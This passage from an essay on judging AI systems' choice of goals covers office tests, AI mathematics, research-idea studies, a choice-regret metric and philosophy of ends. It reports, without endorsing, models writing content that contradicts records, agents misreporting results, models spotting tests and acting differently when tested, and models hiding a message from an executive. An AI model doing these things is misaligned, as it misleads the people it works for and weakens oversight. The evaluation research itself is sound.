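The surroundings hardly changed the overall share of runs that produced something, which was 16.0% in the empty folder, but some models' shares changed a lot, in opposite directions. With the files present, Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 10.7% to 32.2%, while that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.79. In Szeider's study, Claude Sonnet 4 had spent all three runs examining its own nature. When given the public-service files, it typically read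 each one once, wrote a summary and stopped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently from the other nine models. When told to see what needed doing, it worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of runs, although it also wrote something that contradicted the records in 35% of runs. In the potion game, the same model kept choosing the first potion on the list and failing to make it, so its behaviour there would have been a very poor guide to its behaviour in the office.

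Whether an active agent is better depends on who is choosing the agent. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to select an assistant for advising applicants. The university picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the files the model wrote contradicted the records.

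## Can AI systems pick research problems worth solving?

An office assistant that waits for instructions may suit its employer well, but scientists have to decide what to work on. They earn credit for asking a good question as well as for answering it. Psychologists call the skill of coming up with good questions "problem finding", and the best-known study of it followed a group of art students.

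### Problem finding in people

In *The Creative Vision* (1976), the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi describe an experiment with 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student chose some of the 27 objects on a table, arranged them as a still life and drew the result. He also decided what the drawing would be about. Observers recorded how many objects each student handled, how unusual his choices were and how closely he examined them before drawing.

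One student might pick up two objects and start sketching, while another might handle a dozen and keep rearranging them. Experts tended to rate the drawings of students who explored more as more original, though not much better in technique. About seven years later, many of the former students had given up art, but those who had explored more tended to be more successful as artists.

The link with later success was modest, and the group had only 31 people. In a group that size, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.3 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The artists who explored more may also have been more motivated, which would help them anyway, and success in art depends on the taste of critics and galleries. But the researchers measured how people chose a problem separately from how well they solved it, which AI tests rarely do.

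### What the mathematics record shows

The strongest evidence of AI research ability comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude came on 20 November.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of these results, about 234, as full solutions, which suggests a success rate of about 6%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

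The solutions also impressed specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in the model's solutions to two very different problems, which he calls "deeply creative". OpenAI had supplied both problems, so the creativity he describes is in the method.

People also drew up the lists of problems used to measure AI capability. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. If a model had posed an excellent new question in August, hardly any papers would have mentioned it by December, so it would not have made the top 100. Many of AI's earlier successes were on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

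Working mathematicians proposed the problems for another list, which the research group Epoch AI describes in *About FrontierMath*. An editorial board rejected any problem it considered less than "moderately interesting". Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check. This makes scoring practical but leaves out questions whose answer would be a new concept or a better explanation.

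A few models can choose from such lists. TheoremDB's *A public workspace for machine mathematics* offers a ready-made prompt for having ChatGPT pick a promising open problem from its directory, preferably one with "a concrete gap" to work on. ChatGPT then chooses the goal, but the prompt emphasizes whether a problem is ready to work on and doesn't mention whether the answer would matter.

A model may also have to choose when it can't solve the problem it was given. About 27% of OpenAI's results, or 100, settle special cases, and someone has to decide which special case is worth proving. The most striking partial result is on the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the mathematician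 Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. If the model picked this target, it showed good judgement. But OpenAI has said only that the result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it's unclear whether the model or OpenAI's staff chose the target.

### Has an AI posed a question that experts took up?

Computer programs were generating research questions long before language models. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It calculated quantities for a store of example graphs and looked for inequalities that held in all of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the graph's independence number, the largest number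 of points that can be chosen with no two joined directly. For four points joined in a row, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung published a proof of the conjecture in 1988.

A machine can pose a question that an expert finds worth answering. But Fajtlowicz chose the quantities his program Graffiti could compare, and mathematicians decided which of its conjectures to work on.

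There seems to be no equally clear case from 2026. The nearest examples are answers that led to more work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, from May, has already inspired further developments. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI doesn't report that the model proposed any of the follow-up work.

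The 2026 record may partly reflect what developers ask for. A company that wants to demonstrate its model's ability will prefer a famous problem, because outsiders already know that it is hard and that people care about the answer. With a new question, experts would need months of work before anyone knew whether it was a good one. The record is therefore weak evidence either way about whether models can pose good problems.

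### Are language models' research ideas any good?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested this more directly in AI research. They asked 49 experts in language processing to write research proposals and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, write others on the same seven topics. Another model put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were the model's. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but they considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

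The 49 experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea only in the top 43% of those they had ever had. The model generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 5% of them were distinct. All seven topics concerned ways of prompting language models, so the researchers had already chosen the broad area of study.

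In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 experts an idea from either a person or a model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The model's ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

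This experiment is the best evidence so far on the quality of models' research ideas, because random assignment kept experts from putting more effort into ideas they liked. It also casts doubt on any test that judges only the proposal, such as asking a model or a person whether an idea sounds interesting. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026.

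Forecasting which ideas will work is a related skill. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained for this task and able to look up papers, was right 77% of the time. On language-processing ideas it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for human experts. The model o3, which was not trained for the task, also did no better than chance.

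A system that predicts which of two methods will score higher on a given benchmark could save researchers a lot of wasted effort. But a method can score very well on a benchmark that isn't worth improving on.

### Judging what is interesting

Mathematicians often choose problems because they find them interesting, so a model that shared their sense of interest might choose well. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra et al., 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with ratings from people recruited online and International Mathematical Olympiad competitors. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, but most models failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings, and their reasons matched people's reasons only weakly.

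When people disagree about a problem, the spread of their ratings matters because a middling average can hide strong enthusiasm, as with the ratings of machine-made games. Predicting only the average overlooks the people who might want to work on the problem. Research may depend on such people, because if everyone in a field had average tastes, many good problems would go unstudied.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance using models from four developers. The models compare problems two at a time, and a statistical method turns their judgements into a ranking. OpenAI's results covered 90 of the 500 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. The ranking does not establish that models can tell which problems matter, because ProofAtlas does not claim that experts agree with it, and the criteria include fame, which a model can judge by remembering what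 people have written. A fairer test would use new problems that nobody has discussed.

### When people set the question

If an agent chooses its own research question and then writes a poor paper, either the question or the work may be at fault, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out. Having people supply the question is one way to separate the two causes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches,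 then graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

People set the question, but the agents had to choose which hypotheses to test and when to give up on them. They were quite good at coming up with hypotheses. The original authors found these similar to their own first approaches, and the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes the reviewers as impressed by the agents' proposed directions. But the agents had trouble deciding which direction deserved more work.

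Each agent tested its most ambitious hypothesis first, using a small or artificial dataset, and moved on to the next one when the test failed. As a result, the agents worked their way down to their least interesting ideas. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had good reason to change course. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended accepting a draft in 15 rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't use the criticism to choose a better research direction.

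Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't unique to Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became stuck on an early conclusion.

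The results partly fit what AI researchers expected. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. The agents completed nearly all the engineering without help, but they also generated reasonable ideas. Their weakness was judging which ideas to keep.

Results from *Into the Unknown* show that agents can fail even when given a direction. In this benchmark, agents write a follow-up to each of 15 recent scientific papers, using a direction from the original author. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses 135 of the resulting papers, instead describes the agents as having to formulate a direction. Both descriptions could be right if the author's direction is broad and the agent has to narrow it. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the first set of checks, which tested whether the reported results and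 methods matched what the agent had done, and none passed all three sets. Because so many papers failed in execution, the scores can't show much about how well the agents chose what to do.

### Why the choice is hard to score

The value of a research problem can take years to become clear, and it can also change quickly. OpenAI's result on the zeta function was astonishing in early October. Just over six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the result redundant for that function. The result also covers a wider family of functions, and its methods may still be useful. Even so, an evaluator would have scored the choice of problem differently in October than in December.

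Luck also makes the choice of problem harder to score. Suppose one researcher picks a problem worth 10 points with a 40% chance of success, and another picks a problem worth 3 points with a 90% chance. The first choice is better on average, at 4 points against 2.7. But if each researcher gets one attempt, the second will score higher 54% of the time, because the first often scores nothing. A stronger problem solver would also get more points from the same choice, which could make the choice look better.

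Evidence usually exists only for problems that someone pursued. Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned some hypotheses, and nobody knows whether those would have worked with better data. Assigning ideas at random, as Si and colleagues did, fills this gap, but their 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of expert work and could test only ideas that someone had already written down.

Experts also disagree about which work is good. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. Someone choosing a research problem has less evidence than these reviewers had, because the work has not been done yet.

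In mathematics, the disagreement extends to whether an AI company should solve these problems at all. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group that OpenAI helped assemble asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined.

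Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, a computer scientist, finds this absurd and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his strange identities. The comparison is a good defence of unrequested work, but Ramanujan chose his own problems, whereas OpenAI chose its model's problems. Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics. By that standard, a problem may be worth less once a machine has solved it in a way that nobody has time to understand.

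## How could the choice of goals be scored?

Mathematicians may need years to find out whether a problem was worth solving. An evaluator who wants a quicker answer can choose smaller goals, decide what each one is worth, and then see which one an AI system picks. Most parts of such a test can be found in existing experiments.

### Building the test

The evaluator starts with a set of goals that a system could attempt in the same setting and that a program or a person can check afterwards. In an open setting, where the system may do anything, the evaluator has to assemble the set later, for example by pooling every goal that any tested system came up with. The system should also be able to decline. *Social Priors* (2026), which measures models' task preferences, lets a model opt out of choosing between two tasks when it would rather do neither.

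The system then names its choice before it starts work. Otherwise it could try several goals and report whichever one went well. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 20 language models. Each model wrote its choice on the first line of its answer and then had to do the task. In one experiment, each model made 720 choices between GDPval tasks from different sectors of the economy. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models weren't told this before they chose.

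Next, the evaluator assigns the system every goal, including those it turned down, many times in fresh sessions. Like the surprise test in the potion game, this shows what the system could have done. Wang and colleagues didn't need this step because they were studying preferences, but without it nobody can tell whether a choice was good for that system. Finally, the evaluator compares the chosen goal with the best one available to the system.

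### Choice regret

Let w be the worth of a goal and p the system's probability of success when someone assigns it that goal. Choice regret is the highest product of the two, minus the product for the goal the system chose:

choice regret = max(w × p) − w_chosen × p_chosen.

Agents A and B from the earlier example can now choose their own goals. A succeeds at the three goals with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. A chooses goal 1 and B chooses goal 2. The table shows the products of success probability and worth under two sets of worths.

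| Worths | Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Chosen goal | Choice regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 0 | A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 5, 0 | B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | A | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 |

Agent B chose better under the first set of worths, and agent A chose better under the second. The agents' skills and choices are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends entirely on who set the worths.

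Regret compares an agent's choice only with the other options open to that agent. By the first set of worths, A should have taken goal 2, even though it fails at that goal four times out of five. An agent that fails at everything has a regret of 0 whatever it picks, so regret means little unless the success probabilities are reported with it. Doubling every worth also doubles every regret, so to compare results across standards, an evaluator can divide regret by the best available product. This gives 10% for A in the first case and 60% for B in the second. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. If it does, the evaluator should subtract the expected damage from each product.

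Small regrets are hard to measure. With 100 attempts at each goal, A's regret of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.2, mostly because goal 2's worth of 5 multiplies any error in its success rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,600 attempts per goal. Estimates of regret also tend to be too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. An evaluator can correct for this by using half the attempts to identify the best goal and the other half to estimate its product.

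A regret above zero has at least two possible causes. Under the first set of worths, A may have passed over goal 2 because it gave that goal too little weight or because it underestimated its own chances. Asking A for its odds before it chooses helps show which cause applies. If A gives itself a 0.15 chance of achieving goal 2, the expected worth of that goal is 0.75, and choosing goal 1 was sensible given that estimate.

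Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected such estimates in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could complete about half. Every model overestimated its chances, but its decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after some failures and made more money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer models are also overconfident, with predicted success on command-line tasks exceeding actual success by 13 to 41 percentage points.

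Overconfidence can make a valuable but unlikely goal look better than it is. Suppose the goals are worth 1, 4 and 0, and A should choose goal 1, with an expected worth of 0.9, over goal 2, with 0.8. If A overestimates each of its chances by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, it calculates expected worths of 1.0 for goal 1 and 1.4 for goal 2, and wrongly picks goal 2. An evaluator who saw only the choice might conclude that A valued goal 2 too highly.

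### Measuring the tendency behind a choice

A single regret figure covers one set of goals and one way of valuing them. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that people often confuse capabilities and propensities with observed performance. They argue that both are dispositions, which concern what a system would do in other circumstances. To measure a propensity, an evaluator therefore has to vary the circumstances and see when the system's choice changes.

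The method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is a good model for scoring the choice of goals. They wrote about 250 questions for each propensity and kept them easy, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. In one example, a system should take the most money, and it chooses between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. The ideal band, meaning the range of preferences that lead to the right choice, is therefore wider for the second question. The researchers use the answers to many questions with different bands to estimate where the system lies on a scale whose marked levels run from −3 to +3.

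An evaluator could do the same with goals by fixing goal 1's worth at 1 and gradually raising goal 2's. A should switch to goal 2 when goal 2's worth passes 4.5, because 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If A switches only at 9, it strongly favours the safer goal. B should switch at about 0.83, since it is better at goal 2. Comparing each agent's switching point with its ideal one separates its tendency from its skill.

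Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found large differences between models that were not told to be bold or careful. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78, which is mildly cautious. Adding propensities to capabilities improved prediction only slightly on six ordinary benchmarks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gain was 0.019 for benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on, and it was not significant for the benchmarks it was trained on. But prediction on the new benchmarks improved for 10 of the 12 models, even though nobody had designed these tests to measure propensities.

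Even with an agreed standard, someone has to decide where each ideal band lies, and the researchers used a language model for this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* checks this approach on 28 propensities, including the need for achievement and self-direction. GPT-4o wrote more than 8,000 questions, each aimed at a particular band, and GPT-5.1 judged the bands without seeing the targets. The judged band matched the target exactly for 30.5% of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. One level is a large difference on a seven-level scale, and two language models can agree and both be wrong.

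### The regress objection

An evaluator needs a reason to give goal 2 a worth of 5, for example that it would save more lives. But saving lives is also a goal that someone chose. If a critic asks why saving lives should come before preserving knowledge or reducing pain, any answer will rely on a further goal. The series of reasons either never ends or ends at a goal that someone picked without a further reason.

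Even if no one disputed the worths, the test would seem to measure something other than goal selection. If the evaluator tells the system what each goal is worth, the system has in effect received a single goal, to get the highest product, and the rest is calculation. If the evaluator keeps the worths secret, the system has to work out what the evaluator values, which is goal inference. Choice regret becomes one more goal-relative metric, with the evaluator's goal implicit in the worths.

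An agent can also be given almost any score, depending on the value assigned to each goal. Take an agent that has some chance of success at the goal it chose and at one other. If the other goals are worth nothing, its regret is 0. If the chosen goal is worth nothing and the other is worth something, it has lost all the value it could have achieved. Leike and Hutter's proofs about universal intelligence rely on the same freedom. Buchanan and Foster (2026) make a similar point about models that manage money in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They write that when economic ends conflict, "no choice is correct in the abstract", because the answer depends on preference, not analysis.

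Some choices are bad by almost any standard, but tests that rely on them don't reveal much. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models pairs of investments in which one option was clearly better on return and risk, and every model got a perfect score. They also tested for circular preferences, and the scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, where 1 means no circular preferences. Such preferences are a real problem, since a trader could exploit them to take money from the model's owner. But both A and B would pass these tests even if A always chose goal 1 and B always chose goal 2.

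The objection therefore rules out a neutral score for choosing goals, but a score that isn't neutral may still be useful. The weights in an ordinary benchmark also rest on someone's goals, and the results still help people who share those goals. How useful a score for choosing goals is depends on where the worths come from.

### Where the worths could come from

The simplest reply is to publish the standard. Readers who disagree with it can then recalculate with their own, as they can with benchmark weights, provided they also have the choices and all the success probabilities. Publishing the worths before the test stops an evaluator from picking them afterwards to favour one system, but it lets developers train for them. The evaluator could avoid both problems by giving a sealed copy to a third party before the test and publishing it afterwards. These steps don't give a reader who rejects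 the worths a reason to accept them.

Reporting regret under several standards shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose goal 3 is worth no more than either of the others. Then A made its best choice if goal 2 is worth at most 4.5 times as much as goal 1, and B made its best choice if goal 2 is worth at least five-sixths as much as goal 1. Between those limits, both agents have a regret of 0 although they chose different goals, so evaluators with quite different values could agree that both chose well. One of the two standards in the table is just above this range, and the other is well below it.

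Someone still has to choose the standards, and combining them into one ranking runs into a problem from voting theory. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single voter dictates the result. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies this to benchmarks and proposes a partial ranking, which can leave two systems unranked when the criteria disagree about them, as the two standards do about A and B. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases with milder conflict. If all the models can be placed on one line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls on both sides, majority voting can produce a consistent order. Averaging regrets avoids Arrow's theorem by using amounts as well as ranks, but someone then has to decide how much each standard counts.

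People who will live with the results have a better claim to set the worths than an outside evaluator. Suppose the three goals are improvements to a park and ten residents rate them. Six residents give the goals worths of 3, 1 and 1, and four give 1, 5 and 0. The averages are 2.2, 2.6 and 0.6. By these averages, A and B each chose their best goal. But if the evaluator calculates regret for each resident and then takes the average, A gets 0.04 and B gets 0.54. B's 0.54 comes from the residents' disagreement, because B could not have done better for the group. Goal 2 produces an average of 1.56, and goal 1 would have produced 1.1.

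The evaluator also has to decide which residents to ask, and people can't rate a goal that hasn't occurred to anyone yet. When they rate it later, they may disagree as much as the people who rated machine-made games did. The problem is much smaller for an assistant with a single principal, because the natural standard is how much the principal values each goal, though the test then mostly measures how well the assistant infers the principal's goals.

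Another approach is to score a goal by how much pursuing it improves something almost everyone finds useful, such as later performance on unseen tasks, as in the tests of autotelic agents on held-out goals. Nobody has to rate the goals one by one, and a system can get credit for a goal that the designers never imagined. To calculate regret, though, the evaluator would have to let separate copies of the system pursue each goal and then test them all. Choosing the unseen tasks also means deciding again how much weight different goals should get. And this standard undervalues goals that are useful but teach the system little or nothing, such as watering tomatoes for the hundredth time.

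Finally, an evaluator can describe choices without ranking them, as Wang and colleagues do. They found that models chose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of a creative task of similar length. This difference was greater in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Among the GDPval tasks, the models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate.

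An estate agency would want to know about this preference before letting a model decide what to work on, whether or not anyone considers it a fault. But even describing the preference depends on categories that someone has chosen. When the 20 models labelled the questions for features such as how helpful an answer could be, their agreement was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Comparing models with people doesn't supply a standard either. Molinaro and colleagues note that it isn't always desirable for a model to choose the goals that people would.

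### What would spoil the test

A model that recognises a test may pick the goal it thinks the examiner wants. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would identify the test about 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors. This shows that models can spot a test when asked, but not that they consider the possibility unprompted. Evidence about the effect on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests.

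Wang and colleagues think their results are fairly safe from this problem because the models had to do the work they chose and there was no obvious right answer. A test of choice regret is less safe because it has a right answer. A model that guesses what each option is worth can score well even if it would choose differently in ordinary use. Evaluators can make this less likely by putting the choice inside a longer, realistic job and comparing the results with choices from real use.

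The order of the options can also decide the result. Buchanan and Foster gave models two identical investments and measured how evenly they chose between them, on an index where 1 is perfectly even. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Position had little effect when one option was clearly better, but a test of goal choice often needs to measure close decisions. Adding a third, worse investment also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, so even a goal that no system would choose can affect the result.

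Buchanan and Foster dealt with position by showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a model chooses goal 1 on 80% of runs when goal 1 comes first, and goal 2 on 60% of runs when goal 2 comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then 1.39 in one order and 0.41 in the other. Half the difference, 0.49, is the preference for goal 1, which means the model would choose it 62% of the time if position had no effect. Half the sum, 0.90, is the effect of position. An evaluator who only ran the order with goal 1 first would have reported a preference of 80%.

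Prompt wording may matter as much as the goals. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied when models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. They randomly varied 12 features of the situation across 23 models and 11 settings. Instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently or to avoid unwanted actions had some of the largest effects. A phrase such as "use your initiative" could easily change which goal a system chooses. The role a model is playing matters too. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a measure of task preference ranked harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model played an evil character.

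Järviniemi and colleagues recommend reporting how behaviour changes when one feature changes, because this separates competing explanations better than an overall rate does. *Social Priors* similarly changes only who benefits from a task, such as a user, a third party or the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against circular analysis, in which researchers adjust a scenario until it produces the behaviour they are looking for and then treat that behaviour as a finding. An evaluator who rewrites a prompt until a model picks an impressive goal makes the same mistake.

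Developers can also train a model to pass the test. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then matched the target closely. A developer who knew the worths in a goal-choice test could probably train a model to match them. That would be good if the worths were those of the model's users, but low regret would no longer show how the model chooses among unfamiliar goals. Evaluators can keep some goals secret and replace them regularly. They should also test goals of a different kind, since a model might learn the standard without learning anything more general about choosing.

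### What a report of the test should state

- Which goals were on offer, who picked them, and whether the system could decline or propose its own.
- The full prompt, including any role the system had to play, and what the system knew about the worths.
- Who set the worths, on whose behalf, and whether they did so before seeing any choices.
- How often the system chose each goal, in each order of the options.
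- The system's success rate on every goal, the number of attempts, and its own estimate of its chances.
- Choice regret under each standard, with margins of error.
- How far the choices changed with the wording, and any sign that the system recognised a test.
- Whether the developer could have trained the system on the same goals or worths.

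## Should choosing goals count as part of capability?

An evaluator who has measured how well a system chooses goals could include the result in the system's capability score, alongside coding and mathematics, or report it in a separate account of how the system tends to behave. The better option depends partly on whether reason can choose goals at all, which philosophers have long disputed, and partly on what developers would do to raise the score.

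### Reasons to keep them apart

Philosophers call a goal final if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it only as a step towards something else. Instrumental goals are also called subgoals. Catching a train is a subgoal for almost all passengers, while seeing a friend at the other end may be a final goal.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argued that reason helps people only with the steps toward a goal. A merchant can use arithmetic to work out what sum will pay a debt, but he wouldn't do so if he didn't care about the debt. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". For him, passions include all desires, and they can't be true or false because they don't describe the world. He thought people could call a desire unreasonable only when it came with a mistaken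 belief, as when someone wants a fruit they wrongly expect to taste good. Otherwise, he wrote, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

If Hume is right, a test of intelligence should not assess final goals, because intelligence cannot get them right or wrong. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The thesis has minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

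The thesis doesn't need Hume's theory to be true. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, which would pursue any reward.

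Keeping goal choice separate from capability is also practical, because people mostly use capability scores to find out what a system could do for whoever directs it. Suppose an index gives 80% of its weight to success on assigned tasks and 20% to choosing goals well. One system scores 70 on assigned tasks and 90 on choosing goals, for a total of 74. Another scores 75 and 50, for a total of 70. A hospital that assigns every task itself should buy the second system, but the index ranks the first one higher. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has the same problem. It needs to know what the model could do under a malicious user's direction, and a score that includes how well the model chooses goals would make that harder to judge.

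### Can people reason about final goals?

Hume is hard to cite in support of scoring the choice of means but not the choice of ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, it is doubtful that Hume held the view now named after him, because he thought that, strictly speaking, only beliefs could be unreasonable. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher John Broome, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. Most people would call him unreasonable for his choice of means, but Hume could not, because none of the man's beliefs is false.

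Christine Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She argues that nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some other principle directs them to adopt certain ends. If there is no reason to count grains of sand, it is hard to see why anyone would have a reason to buy a better sieve for the job.

The philosopher Henry Richardson makes the most detailed case for reasoning about ends in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), which answers several objections. One is that people deliberate from their ends and so can't deliberate about them. Garver, reviewing the book, describes someone who starts out wanting to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing as they see more of medical training and work. Another objection is that ends conflict and share no common scale. Richardson replies that people's firmest judgements are often about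 particular cases, so a particular case can correct a general principle. A third objection, close to the regress objection to scoring goals, is that all justification has to stop somewhere. Richardson agrees, but thinks the person deliberating decides where it stops, and that no single end is permanently exempt from deliberation.

The example of the would-be doctor doesn't quite refute Hume. A Humean can say that this person wanted an interesting and useful life all along, and that medicine was only a means to it. A Humean could probably redescribe any change of heart this way. But "an interesting and useful life" is so vague that most of the thinking goes into deciding what such a life would contain.

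Richardson's chapter *Specifying ends* treats making an end more specific as a kind of reasoning distinct from applying a rule or finding a means. Someone who wants to be a good parent might decide that this includes eating dinner with the children. Dinner is then part of what being a good parent means to them, rather than a means to good parenting later on. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes avoiding arbitrary choices by choosing the version that fits best with one's other ends. A parent who is also a nurse on evening shifts might choose breakfast instead of dinner.

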